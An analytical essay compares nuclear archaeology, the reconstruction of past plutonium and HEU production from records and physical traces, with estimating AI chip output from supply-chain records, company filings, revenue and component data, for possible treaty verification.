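# Reconstructing fissile material production and AI chip output: how the two problems differ

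## What is being reconstructed in each case

Fissile material is plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU) that can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. States have produced it since the 1940s for weapons and for naval, research and power reactors. At the start of 2025 the world held about 1,240 metric tons of HEU and 570 tons of separated plutonium, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of outside experts. These totals have to be estimates because only the United States and the United Kingdom have publicly declared their military stocks (Göttsche, *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, 2024).

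Nuclear archaeology is the reconstruction of past fissile material production from physical traces, waste and operating records. *Nuclear Archaeology* (Fetter, 1993) described it as a new field and proposed two of its techniques.

Some researchers now want a comparable figure for AI chips, the finished processor packages that data centres use to train or run AI models. Chip companies do not consistently publish how many they sell. Governments might one day agree to restrict large AI training runs, and would then need to know how many chips exist and who has them. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed the record of nuclear inspection for lessons that could inform such agreements. How far those lessons apply depends a good deal on how fissile material and chips are each made.

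### Making plutonium and weapon-usable uranium

Plutonium forms inside nuclear reactors. Reactor fuel contains two main isotopes of uranium, which are forms of the element with different masses. Atoms of the lighter isotope, uranium-235, split when slow neutrons hit them, and each split releases energy and about 2.4 new neutrons. According to Fetter, in a reactor built to produce plutonium, on average one of those neutrons splits another atom and keeps the reaction steady, another 0.4 are lost without splitting anything, and about one is absorbed by an atom of the heavier isotope, uranium-238. That atom becomes uranium-239, which decays within minutes to neptunium-239 and then, over several days, to plutonium-239.

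The yield is about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of operation, so a reactor running at 100 megawatts for 300 days would make roughly 30 kilograms. According to Göttsche, a moderately sophisticated weapon can contain as little as 3 to 4 kilograms. The reactor's output would then be enough for seven to ten weapons, once a reprocessing plant had chemically separated the plutonium from the spent fuel. During operation, some neutrons also strike the permanent parts of the reactor. The neutron fluence, which is the total number of neutrons that have passed through a unit area of those parts over their life, leaves a trace that remains after each load of fuel is removed.

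Enrichment plants produce HEU without a reactor. Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235 by weight, and weapons-grade uranium typically contains 93 per cent. A plant raises the concentration by exploiting the slight difference in mass between uranium-235 and uranium-238. Each stage enriches the uranium very little, so operators connect hundreds of stages in series, or tens with the most modern centrifuges. The plant separates the natural uranium "feed" into enriched "product" and depleted "tails". The tails stay at the plant.

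A mass balance links the feed, product and tails. For example, 1,005.5 kilograms of natural uranium contains about 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. If a plant turns it into 5.5 kilograms of product at 93 per cent, the product contains 5.1 kilograms of the uranium-235, and the remaining 2 kilograms are in 1,000 kilograms of tails at 0.2 per cent. A plant that made some 220 kilograms of ordinary reactor fuel, enriched to 3 per cent, could leave the same amount of tails at the same enrichment. No one can tell which product a plant made from the weight and uranium-235 content of the tails alone. Fetter pointed out that a state could therefore hide HEU by claiming to have made an amount of reactor fuel that would have used the same feed and enrichment work.

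### From chip design to data centre

A chain of companies produces AI chips. Nvidia, the largest seller, designs its chips and contracts out every phase of manufacturing. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names the company's main suppliers, and the list also outlines the production process.

A foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, patterns many copies of the design onto a silicon wafer. Nvidia uses TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. The wafer is then cut into separate dies, some of which will be defective. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory that feeds data to the processor at high speed.

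Advanced packaging then joins dies and memory into one AI chip. The usual process is TSMC's CoWoS, which *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains. It was published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. CoWoS places the processor die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections. A finished chip may hold more than one die. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have two, so counting each die as a chip would double the total.

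Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the final products. Most AI chips end up in servers, and in the Blackwell generation the most popular format is a rack of 72 chips. Some of Nvidia's direct customers are server makers, system integrators and distributors, so the buyer Nvidia records may not be the company that runs the chip. According to Epoch AI's methodology, Google designs the overall architecture of its own chips, called TPUs, and the chip company Broadcom does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google.

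A count of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity, since newer models are much faster than older ones. Analysts therefore often convert to H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A seventh-generation TPU's peak rate is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of these TPUs count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the chips' specifications, and real performance can differ.

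A plutonium total in tons also combines different kinds of material, though the differences are smaller. The US government's 2009 inventory of 95.4 tons included 81.3 tons of weapons-grade plutonium, and the rest contained a higher proportion of the isotope plutonium-240.

### The stock identity

Whatever the product, the same bookkeeping applies:

**present stock = past production + transfers in − transfers out − losses**

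*The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2012) gives a fully worked case for plutonium. It lists the department's receipts and removals line by line, and these can be regrouped under the terms of the identity.

| Term | US government plutonium, to September 2009 (metric tons) | Counterpart for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Past production | 104.1 | Finished chips leaving the packaging and test lines |
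| Transfers in | 7.6, from foreign countries and US industry | Imports and purchases |
| Transfers out | 1.0, to foreign countries and US industry | Exports and resale |
| Losses | 13.0: waste 7.8, wartime use and tests 3.4, fission and transmutation 1.3, decay 0.5 | Breakdown, retirement, destruction |
| Stock expected from the records | 97.8, after 0.1 for classified transactions and rounding | No public equivalent |
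| Stock actually held | 95.4 | No public equivalent |

The records imply that the department should have 97.8 tons of plutonium, but it has 95.4. This 2.4-ton gap between the recorded and physical stock is called the inventory difference. Because the accounting identity always holds, at least one entry must be wrong, and the department thinks a large part of the gap comes from understating how much plutonium went into waste. On paper, 2.4 tons is enough for hundreds of weapons, but Göttsche adds that it is unclear whether any of the missing material ever existed.

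For the world as a whole, transfers cancel out, and an analyst needs only production and losses to estimate the stock. For a single state, the analyst must also count transfers, and here the two problems start to differ. Production accounts for 93 per cent of all the plutonium the US government ever acquired, so reconstructing American output would provide most of what is needed to estimate the American stock. But if a country buys all its AI chips abroad, an analyst who knew exactly what the foundries made still would not know how many chips that country holds.

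The two stocks also age differently. Radioactive decay removed only half a ton from the American plutonium stock over 65 years, so an error in the 1950 records still affects estimates of the stock today. AI chips last several years, and output has grown so fast that Epoch AI estimates the latest two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all AI computing capacity even if no chip ever wore out. Epoch AI therefore does not subtract retired chips. Strictly speaking, its running total measures past output, which for now is close to the current stock.

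### Declarations, independent estimates and their uses

A declaration is an owner's statement of what it has produced or holds. The American plutonium balance is a declaration that updates the first full account, which the U.S. Department of Energy released in 1996. The British defence ministry's first declaration, in 1998, was a single sentence listing 7.6 tons of plutonium, 21.9 tons of HEU and 15,000 tons of other uranium.

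Even an honest owner may not have an exact account of its material. Many American records from before 1969 survive only in summary form. Between the two American declarations, the estimate of plutonium in waste rose from 3.9 to 9.7 tons. Most of the increase was newly discarded material, but some came from the Department of Energy revising its estimates of what it had discarded decades earlier.

An independent estimate is a figure worked out by someone other than the owner. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, gives such estimates in country-by-country tables, and Epoch AI's chip counts are also independent estimates. Chip companies occasionally make declarations. Nvidia's chief executive has given cumulative shipments for two generations of chips, and Amazon has disclosed volumes for one of its own, but Google discloses no TPU volumes.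 Epoch AI used the Nvidia statement to check an estimate it had built from Nvidia's revenue. That estimate is independent in the sense that Epoch AI did the calculation, but the revenue figures came from Nvidia.

In the nuclear case, people want the figure mainly to check a declaration. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which must judge whether the declaration is complete. When South Africa joined the treaty after giving up its weapons, it handed over thousands of pages of documents, from which the IAEA could calculate how much highly enriched uranium (HEU) the country ought to have. Göttsche reports that poor knowledge of the enrichment waste left an uncertainty of 526 kilograms of uranium-235 in that calculation. South Africa said the actual discrepancy was less than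 a fifth of this. In 1993 the IAEA accepted the declared inventory as consistent with the operating history, though it could not strictly rule out further production. Inspectors spent years remeasuring the waste before they stated that they had accounted for all the HEU.

Even a false declaration is of some use. Baker argues that the duty to report forces a cheating state to tell detailed lies, which are easier to catch. If a government declares how many missiles it keeps at each base, inspecting one base can expose a lie, whereas checking a national total would require knowing about many bases.

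A disarmament agreement also needs a baseline. As arsenals shrink, hidden material matters more, because a state that under-declared its stock could later build new warheads while its rivals could not. Göttsche warns that if the United States cut its arsenal to several hundred warheads, the uncertainty in its fissile material might amount to about as many warheads as it had left.

An estimate of how much fissile material a state has produced can put an upper bound on its hidden weapons, even if nobody can find them directly. Göttsche illustrates this with a very rough North Korean stock of 35 kilograms of plutonium and 750 kilograms of HEU. Errors of 10 per cent for plutonium and 20 per cent for HEU would leave room for about seven undeclared warheads, which would rule out a secret arsenal of fifty but not prove that there are no hidden warheads.

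Chip counts have so far mostly served less demanding purposes. Epoch AI collects its figures to understand AI progress and its effects on society. The figures can also inform export policy. American licensing rules require that exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to US customers, and Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* presents its data as a way to evaluate that condition. An estimate that is off by a third may be good enough for these uses, but it would be far too imprecise to detect that a government had hidden a tenth of its chips.

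### Baker's likenesses and differences

Baker's appendix on the nuclear analogy lists similarities and differences between verification in the two fields, mostly in a line or two each. These are judgements from 2023 about verifying compliance with future treaties, and they need testing before anyone relies on them to reconstruct past production.

Baker describes several similarities between the two fields, starting with dual use. Enrichment plants make reactor fuel as well as bomb material, and a data centre that trains a forbidden AI system could also train a permitted one, so a large stock does not prove wrongdoing in either field. Both fields involve secrets that owners want to protect even when they comply, such as centrifuge designs in one case and private data or chip designs in the other. In both, rules may have to bind companies as well as governments, agreements could be between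 two states or many, and verification would have to withstand a state determined to cheat. Baker also holds that verified accounts would help in both cases, covering uranium in one and high-end AI chips in the other.

Accounting is the similarity most directly relevant to counting chips, but the nuclear record clearly shows its limits. Accounts that balance at every known site do not rule out other sites. For decades, IAEA inspections concentrated on the facilities that states had declared, and they repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

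One difference Baker notes is that centrifuges enriching uranium for weapons scatter distinctive particles, which inspectors can detect by sampling the surroundings. Baker sees no obvious counterpart for AI. An AI treaty might also require inspectors to check what software a chip has been running, a task nuclear inspectors have never faced. Governments negotiated nuclear verification after clear demonstrations of what the weapons could do, while some of the risks from AI were still speculative when Baker wrote.

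The remaining difference seems to make chip output easier to reconstruct. Baker describes the supply chain for high-end chips as highly concentrated, and the nuclear industry as relatively dispersed. Later data only partly support this. Epoch AI estimates that four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other advanced dies went into phones, PCs and similar products. Packaging and memory output are therefore much better guides to how many AI chips there can be than wafer output alone.

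Baker left two questions open. One is whether inspectors could verify compliance without learning valuable trade secrets, as nuclear inspectors largely do. The other is whether inspection would be affordable for AI, as states have found it to be for nuclear technology, given the number of facilities and the amount of equipment involved.

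## Who holds the evidence of production

In a military nuclear programme, one state usually owns the plants, keeps the production records and decides who may read them. A commercially sold AI chip passes through several companies, and each sale leaves records with both the buyer and the seller. Anyone investigating chip output may therefore find evidence of the same production run at several companies.

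### One owner and one set of books

Until 1954 the US government owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and contractors held it in government plants. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the law did not begin to allow private ownership until the mid-1960s. A separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, began work in 1975, but it oversees privately owned material. The agency that made plutonium for weapons therefore also owned it and kept the accounts.

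Britain's arrangement was similar. From 1954 the UK Atomic Energy Authority ran both the site now called Sellafield, which produced and separated plutonium, and Aldermaston, which made it into weapon parts. Staff recorded each transfer of material between sites. Decades later, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Plutonium and Aldermaston* reconstructed the account from these records, relying mainly on Sellafield's deliveries and checking them against Aldermaston's receipts where these survived. Until 1971, however, both sites belonged to the same organisation.

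According to the records, 16.83 tons of plutonium entered Aldermaston and 13.61 tons left, so 3.22 tons should have remained. The audited stock was 3.51 tons, 0.29 tons more. A surplus is less alarming than a shortage, but it means that the records omit some deliveries or overstate some removals. The early records also do not identify the site that sent another 0.37 tons.

The United States and Britain are the only states to have declared their military stocks of fissile material, and the production histories they give differ greatly in detail. The American declarations give annual production at each site, as Göttsche notes, while the British plutonium account covers only what entered and left Aldermaston. Nobody had ever combined the records of each British reactor's output, and the Ministry of Defence could not tell without an exhaustive search whether all those records survived.

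American and British records are weakest for the early decades. The US government collected only limited accounting data until 1970, and 68 per cent of the inventory difference in its 1996 plutonium account arose before the late 1960s. A British minister told Parliament in 1981 that the nuclear industry had not used the concept of "material unaccounted for" until April 1970, so no comparable earlier figures existed (Hansard, 1981).

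The British uranium records were worse. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* quotes a 2006 government review which found that a considerable number of early records had been destroyed. Some surviving records had no units, so the reviewers had to work out what was being measured. Others gave no enrichment level, which is needed to calculate how much uranium-235 a batch contained. Some also did not distinguish new HEU from recycled material.

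Later readers can misinterpret even intact records. A report on waste at Dounreay, a Scottish nuclear site, gave the impression that 170 kilograms of uranium-235 had gone missing between 1965 and 1968. The government's review found no evidence of a loss. The impression came from a misreading of 30-year-old accounting terms, according to Modern Power Systems' *No evidence of loss found*.

Secrecy limits access to the surviving evidence. The US government completed a history of its HEU production in 2001, but in January 2005 it refused a freedom-of-information request for the whole document. It released the history in 2006, after the requester appealed (U.S. Department of Energy, 2006). The British review of 2006 left out much of its underlying detail to protect information about warheads and submarines. Papers already open to the public can also become unavailable. The UK Ministry of Defence's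 *Review of nuclear archive records* says that some files on the weapons programme have been removed from general access while the ministry reassesses them. According to The National Archives, a department can recall its own files without giving a reason.

A single owner's records can still be checked against one another. *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology* (Reistad, Glaser and colleagues, 2022) tries this with JEEP II, a small Norwegian research reactor that ran from 1966 to 2018. For one day in 2010, it compares a paper chart of how much the coolant warmed as it passed through the core with a digital file of the current from radiation detectors. Both readings depend on the reactor's power, but they come from completely independent sensors. Together with the operators' handwritten log, they show when the reactor was running. Its output that day, calculated from those times, was 67.1 per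 cent of the maximum. For a reactor suited to making plutonium, the same method would be a first step towards estimating how much it had made.

A forger would have to change the chart, the file and the log consistently. But all three were in the operator's archive, and an operator can lose or discard records without forging anything. No regulation sets how long they must be kept, and the surviving paper charts cover only 2008 to 2013. In 2008 North Korea gave the United States about 18,000 pages of operating records to support its plutonium declaration. The International Panel on Fissile Materials thought such a large set would be very difficult to falsify consistently. Little is publicly known about what the American reviewers concluded.

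### The records behind a chip order

To see how chip records differ, suppose an American designer sells 100,000 AI chips to an American cloud company. Each chip has two dies and eight stacks of memory, so the order needs 200,000 working dies and 800,000 memory stacks. The foundry gets 50 working dies from each wafer, so it needs 4,000 wafers. The chips fill about 1,390 racks, at 72 chips to a rack. The order is worth $3.5 billion if the chips sell for $35,000 each, which is within the range Epoch AI estimates for Nvidia's GB200.

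The table lists the records that each party would normally hold.

| Holder | Record of the order | Who should hold a matching record |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Orders to suppliers; sale of 100,000 chips | Foundry, memory maker, packager, assembler |
| Foundry | 4,000 wafers processed; payment received | Designer, packager |
| Memory maker | 800,000 stacks sold | Designer or packager |
| Packager | Dies and memory received; 100,000 chips sent out | Foundry, memory maker, designer |
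| Assembler | 100,000 chips received; about 1,390 racks sent out | Designer, packager, buyer |
| Shipper | Weight, dates, sender and recipient | Assembler, buyer, customs offices |
| Customs office | Declared goods, value and origin | Exporter, importer, customs office across the border |
| Buyer | Payment; racks added to its list of assets | Assembler, shipper |
| Auditor | Notes on the invoices and stock it checked | The company it audited |

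To hide the order, the designer could start by deleting its record of the sale. The foundry would still have a record of 4,000 wafers and the payment for them. The two companies might agree to record the dies as defective, but the memory maker would still have a record of selling 800,000 stacks for those chips. The memory maker, the assembler and the buyer would have to change their books too. At least five companies would therefore have to take part, in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and wherever the assembler built the racks. If they had planned the deception from the start, they would also have needed to give false declarations to customs and false documents to their auditors.

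Hiding where chips go is much easier than hiding how many were made. Smugglers have already falsified shipping papers for Nvidia chips bound for China. But the designer and the foundry would still have correct production figures, so false shipping papers interfere more with finding chips than with counting total output.

Some orders involve fewer companies than the table suggests. TSMC is often both foundry and packager, and Samsung makes both dies and memory. Google both designs and buys its TPUs. Hiding a batch of TPUs would still involve Broadcom, TSMC, a memory maker and an assembler, but no separate buyer would have to change its books.

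### The argument from independent counterparties

A counterparty is the other side of a transaction. The case for using counterparties' records to reconstruct chip output rests on four premises:

1. Records of production and sale exist.
2. The companies holding them are independent enough that one cannot simply get the others to falsify theirs.
3. Taken together, the records cover all the chips.
4. An investigator can obtain them.

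If all four premises are true, an investigator can add up total output and catch a company that has reported a false figure. Some of the premises are stronger than others.

The easiest claim to accept is that the records exist. Companies need them to collect payment, pay tax and honour warranties, and American export rules require exporters to keep transaction records for five years. Five years would be far too short for plutonium, but it covers most of the useful life of an AI chip, which Epoch AI puts at three to six years. Still, a transaction does not guarantee good records on both sides. The US Department of Energy had lent small sealed plutonium sources to other countries, and the department's inspector general found its records of them inaccurate. The State Department, the nuclear regulator and the IAEA could not fill the gap, because none of them kept records of the loans (Government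 Executive's *Energy officials can't account for plutonium loaned abroad*, 2002).

The independence of buyers' and sellers' records is more doubtful. Many chip designers depend on TSMC and have few alternatives, so they have a reason to cooperate if TSMC asks for a favour. Nvidia also has financial ties to likely users of its chips. It invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds in its 2026 financial year, mostly to support young AI companies, according to Game Industry Library (2026). Its cloud business runs mostly on hardware it sold and then rented back. None of this is evidence of false accounts, but it means buyers and sellers are sometimes less separate than they appear from their two sets of books.

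A government could put more pressure on a chip's designer, foundry and buyer than any supplier could. If all three are in one country, the state may be able to instruct them all to lie, as China's might with Huawei's chips. The hypothetical chip order is harder to hide mainly because no single government controls every company involved.

Large deceptions about either kind of production also need many people to keep quiet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to help test claims about chip production. The International Panel on Fissile Materials also proposes them for nuclear disarmament, because hiding a significant violation would involve hundreds of officials, scientists, engineers and guards.

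The concentration of chip production makes its records less independent but also helps make them complete. Because a few foundries make nearly all advanced dies, an investigator with access to their books would have few other producers to look for. Foundry records would not be enough on their own, though, because a company could record AI dies as phone or PC dies, and the investigator would need the memory and packaging records to notice. Chips may later pass through distributors and small resellers, whose records are probably less reliable than Nvidia's or TSMC's.

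The weakest assumption is that an investigator can obtain the records. Most invoices are confidential, and public accounts combine thousands of them. Nvidia (2026) reported $89.0 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter ending in July 2026. The imagined order would be about 4 per cent of that total, and an outside reader could not tell from the total whether the order was included.

Legal compulsion is the most direct of three ways around this. Courts, tax offices and export-control agencies can require companies to hand over documents, but their powers are much weaker abroad. For the imagined order, an American investigator would need help from at least Taiwan and South Korea. Scher and Thiergart consider the chip supply chain narrow enough to monitor, but they also conclude that verifying an international agreement would require some participation from the inspected countries.

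Auditors already see confidential invoices, so they could confirm a production figure without publishing the documents behind it. An ordinary financial audit would not establish how many chips a company made, because auditors only check samples to judge whether the accounts are right in money terms. A chip count would need a separate audit with its own standard of accuracy. Auditors also cannot make up for records that nobody kept. The UK Defence Journal reports that the British defence ministry lacked accounting records for more than £6 billion of assets in its 2024–25 accounts. The cause was misclassified spending by the Atomic Weapons Establishment, some of it from as far back as 2007.

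An investigator can also compare buyers' books with sellers'. Epoch AI has done a rough version of this with public data. Analysts' estimates for 2024 implied that Meta accounted for about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia equipment would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending, even though AI was presumably driving that spending up. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13 per cent.

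This is useful, but much less precise than matching invoices. Capital spending includes buildings and other equipment, and in Amazon's case warehouses, and the large cloud companies do not say how much of it goes on AI chips. Buyers also rarely disclose their purchases. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year, but it never confirmed whether it had. If a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro came between the two companies, an investigator with full access to both companies' books might still not find a direct match, and would also need the server maker's records.

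### What securities law makes companies publish

Most of what outsiders know about chip sales comes from documents that companies publish for investors. American securities law requires publicly traded companies to file quarterly reports, such as Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), and an annual report, Form 10-K, which contains audited accounts. These reports give revenue, the value of inventory and commitments to suppliers. Companies must also disclose when a single customer provides at least 10 per cent of revenue, but they do not have to name the customer.

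Nvidia does not have to publish the number of chips it has sold, the price of each model or where the chips are, so outsiders must estimate the number sold from its revenue. The Chinese designer Cambricon, by contrast, gives its total units produced and sold in its annual report.

Sometimes a filing reveals more because something has gone wrong. In early 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export its H20 chip to China. Nvidia then took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments (The Energy Mag, *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales*, 2026). The charge is good evidence that Nvidia had prepared to sell many more H20s, but it is poor evidence of how many chips existed because it combines finished stock with goods Nvidia had only promised to buy.

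The more detailed statements often have weaker legal backing. Epoch AI relies mostly on Nvidia's earnings commentary to divide revenue between chip models. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026), a short report to the regulator, states that the accompanying press release on results and finance chief's commentary are "furnished" and not "filed". Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act lets investors sue over misleading statements in filed documents, but it does not cover furnished ones. General fraud law still applies to the commentary, so Nvidia cannot safely invent figures, but it has more freedom over what to include.

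Companies can also change the categories they report. In May 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced that it would split its data-centre business into two groups, Hyperscale and a second group covering AI clouds, industry and other businesses. This may help analysts work out who is buying the chips, but not which models they bought. Anyone tracking sales over several years will also have to reconcile the new categories with the old ones.

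Companies without publicly traded securities generally do not have to publish these reports. An investigator can learn something about them from the filings of their listed suppliers and customers, but those filings usually include the relevant figures only within a larger total.

### Nuclear programmes bought abroad too

A state may buy reactors or parts for enrichment plants abroad, just as it may buy chips, and the suppliers will have records. Baker includes procurement monitoring among the established ways of looking for undeclared nuclear activity. But suppliers' records cover equipment, so an investigator must still work out how much material the equipment made. North Korea, for example, had a Soviet-supplied research reactor. When the IAEA concluded that the country had separated undeclared plutonium, it could not tell whether the plutonium came from that reactor, another one or both.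 A foundry's invoice is more helpful because it covers the product itself.

States have also traded fissile material directly, and in one case the seller's records made it possible to estimate what the buyer had not disclosed. Britain obtained HEU from the United States under a 1958 defence agreement, but it has not said how much it received after 1980. The International Panel on Fissile Materials worked out an estimate from the American declaration. The United States had removed 32.2 tons of uranium-235 in HEU from its stock through foreign transfers and classified transactions. Of this, 18.6 tons had gone abroad as fuel for civilian research reactors, leaving up to 13.6 tons for military purposes. France had reportedly received only about half a ton of HEU, so nearly all the rest must have gone to Britain.

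At weapons-grade enrichment, that would be at least 14 tons of HEU, more than half of the 26.4 tons Britain had acquired in total. Britain's own enrichment plant could then have made no more than about 12.4 tons. Earlier independent estimates had put the plant's output at 4 to 5 tons. The panel separately estimated 9 to 13 tons from the plant's capacity, which is consistent with the figure from the trade records.

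Foreign records would be much less useful for American plutonium, since nearly all of it was made in the United States. The American and British governments have also kept parts of their plutonium trade secret. Britain's plutonium account includes a classified shipment of 0.47 tons to the United States and another of the same size in return. Neither shipment appears in the American declaration of 1996.

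## Estimating chip output from revenue and components

Analysts without access to chip invoices can estimate output from published figures. A revenue-based estimate divides a seller's revenue by an estimated average price. A component-based estimate calculates how many chips the supply of wafers, memory or packaging could have supported. Epoch AI has tried both methods, and its results can be checked against a few unit counts that chip companies have published.

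### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue and subtracts revenue from networking, the switches and cables that connect chips. The remainder, called compute revenue, has made up 80 to 85 per cent of the data-centre total in recent years. Compute revenue includes a little software and cloud rental, about $2 billion out of roughly $100 billion in 2024, so Epoch AI treats 95 to 99 per cent of it as hardware.

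The next step is to divide the hardware revenue among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's earnings commentary. For the quarter ending in April 2025, Nvidia said that Blackwell chips made up nearly 70 per cent of compute revenue. For some other chips, it gives no split. Its accounts combine the H100 with the H200, a later version with more memory, so Epoch AI had to model the changeover between them from six public data points.

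Finally, Epoch AI divides each model's revenue by an average price. The table shows this calculation for Blackwell in the April 2025 quarter, using revenue figures implied by the growth rates that Nvidia published a year later.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre revenue | From Nvidia's accounts | $39.1 billion |
| Compute revenue | Subtract $5.0 billion of networking | $34.1 billion |
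| Hardware revenue | Subtract about 3 per cent for software and cloud | $33.1 billion |
| Blackwell revenue | Take 70 per cent | $23.2 billion |
| Blackwell chips | Divide by about $37,000 | About 620,000 |

Price is the hardest input to estimate. Buyers negotiate in private, and published prices mix single chips with complete servers. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, put a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip. The bank HSBC put it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Neither figure is exactly the chip price Epoch AI needs, because part of the rack price counts as networking revenue and other companies often supply some of the server parts. Epoch AI settled on $33,000 to $42,000 for the first main Blackwell model, the B200, as sold in these racks. Going from the low end of that range to the high end would by itself reduce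 the count in the table from 700,000 to 550,000.

An analyst estimating plutonium from a reactor's power record can rely on a yield set largely by physics, whereas one estimating chip output from revenue has to use prices that vary by customer and year. Epoch AI's price range for Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation of chips (mainly the H100 and H200), falls from $27,000–$35,000 in 2023 to $22,000–$30,000 in 2025.

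Most of the 90 per cent intervals in Epoch AI's sales dataset extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. The individual entries look more exact than they are because Epoch AI leaves them unrounded, since adding up rounded figures would introduce further small errors. For the first quarter of 2022, for example, it lists 147,645 units of the A100, the chip before Hopper, with an interval from 113,423 to 191,482.

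### Comparing the estimates with company figures

Three comparisons give some idea of how far off the estimates can be.

| Chip | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025, excluding China | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8 per cent too high |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025, excluding China | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15 per cent too low |
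| Amazon Trainium2, to about the end of 2025 | 2.5 million at first | 1.4 million | 79 per cent too high |

The Hopper figure comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. But the revenue Epoch AI assigned to Hopper adds up to about $126 billion. At $30,000 each, that would pay for 4.2 million chips, which Huang could easily have rounded to 4 million. At $25,000 each, it would pay for 5 million, which is much harder to reconcile with his statement.

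Epoch AI offers several possible explanations for the extra $26 billion. Huang may have rounded the revenue heavily, or some of Epoch AI's total may have come from server parts. Epoch AI also assumes no sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip, so any L40 revenue is counted as Hopper revenue. L40 revenue is unlikely to explain much of the gap, since one analyst forecast sales of only $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. Epoch AI may also have assigned too little revenue to the A100 or to Blackwell.

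The final Hopper estimate of 4.3 million cannot be tested against Nvidia's figure, because Epoch AI adjusted the estimate towards it. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a bug in its code that had made prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI sensibly raised its price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to where it had started.

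Blackwell is a better test, and the error there is larger. Huang's slide gave 6 million Blackwell "GPUs", counting both dies in each chip. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because 2.54 million chips contain only about 5.1 million dies.

One possible cause of the Blackwell gap is that Epoch AI assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, but moving enough revenue to correct the Hopper count would close only about half the gap. Another possible cause is that Blackwell chips sold for less than Epoch AI assumed. Its ranges imply an average of about $39,000 per chip, while selling 3 million chips for the same revenue would require an average of about $33,000. The average could have been that low if Nvidia sold many of the cheaper versions, which Epoch AI's prices do not cover. Epoch AI lists both explanations but has not tried to fully resolve the discrepancy.

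The two estimates total 6.84 million chips, 2 per cent below Nvidia's figure of 7 million. The total is this close partly because the estimate for Hopper is too high and the one for Blackwell is too low. These errors would cancel less well in H100-equivalents, because a Blackwell chip has much more computing capacity than a Hopper chip.

### Chips without their own revenue figures

The much larger error for Trainium2, an AI chip that Amazon designs for its own data centres, came from a different method. Amazon does not publish a quarterly breakdown of Trainium revenue, so Epoch AI started by estimating the number of chips at particular data centres. Satellite data and Amazon's statements suggested that two sites serving the AI company Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI then had to guess how many were elsewhere.

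The estimated total depends heavily on the guess. A version of this calculation on Epoch AI's methodology page assumes that the two sites held 70 to 85 per cent of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips, and that Anthropic used 60 to 90 per cent of all Trainium2 chips. The million chips imply a total of about 2.5 million with the lowest shares and about 1.4 million with the highest.

Epoch AI published an estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026. On 5 February Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI adopted that figure in March. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and Epoch AI thinks this ambiguity might add about 10 per cent uncertainty, which is far too little to explain the difference of 1.1 million between the two figures. If the estimates for the two sites were about right, the error came from overestimating the number of chips elsewhere.

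An earlier forecast based on components had come much closer. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's allocation of packaging capacity to predict that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis put production in 2024 at about a quarter of the 2025 level, which would bring the total for both years to nearly 1.4 million. In this case the component method did not require guessing where the chips had gone, though one good forecast does not show that the method is generally better.

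Epoch AI can start its estimate of Google's TPU output from revenue, because Google buys the chips through Broadcom. Broadcom earned almost exactly $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025, of which about 65 per cent, or $13 billion, came from custom chips. Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of that to Google. It estimates the price of each TPU by adding up the cost of its parts and allowing for Broadcom's profit margin. For example, if the parts cost $1,000 and the margin were 60 per cent, the price would be $2,500.

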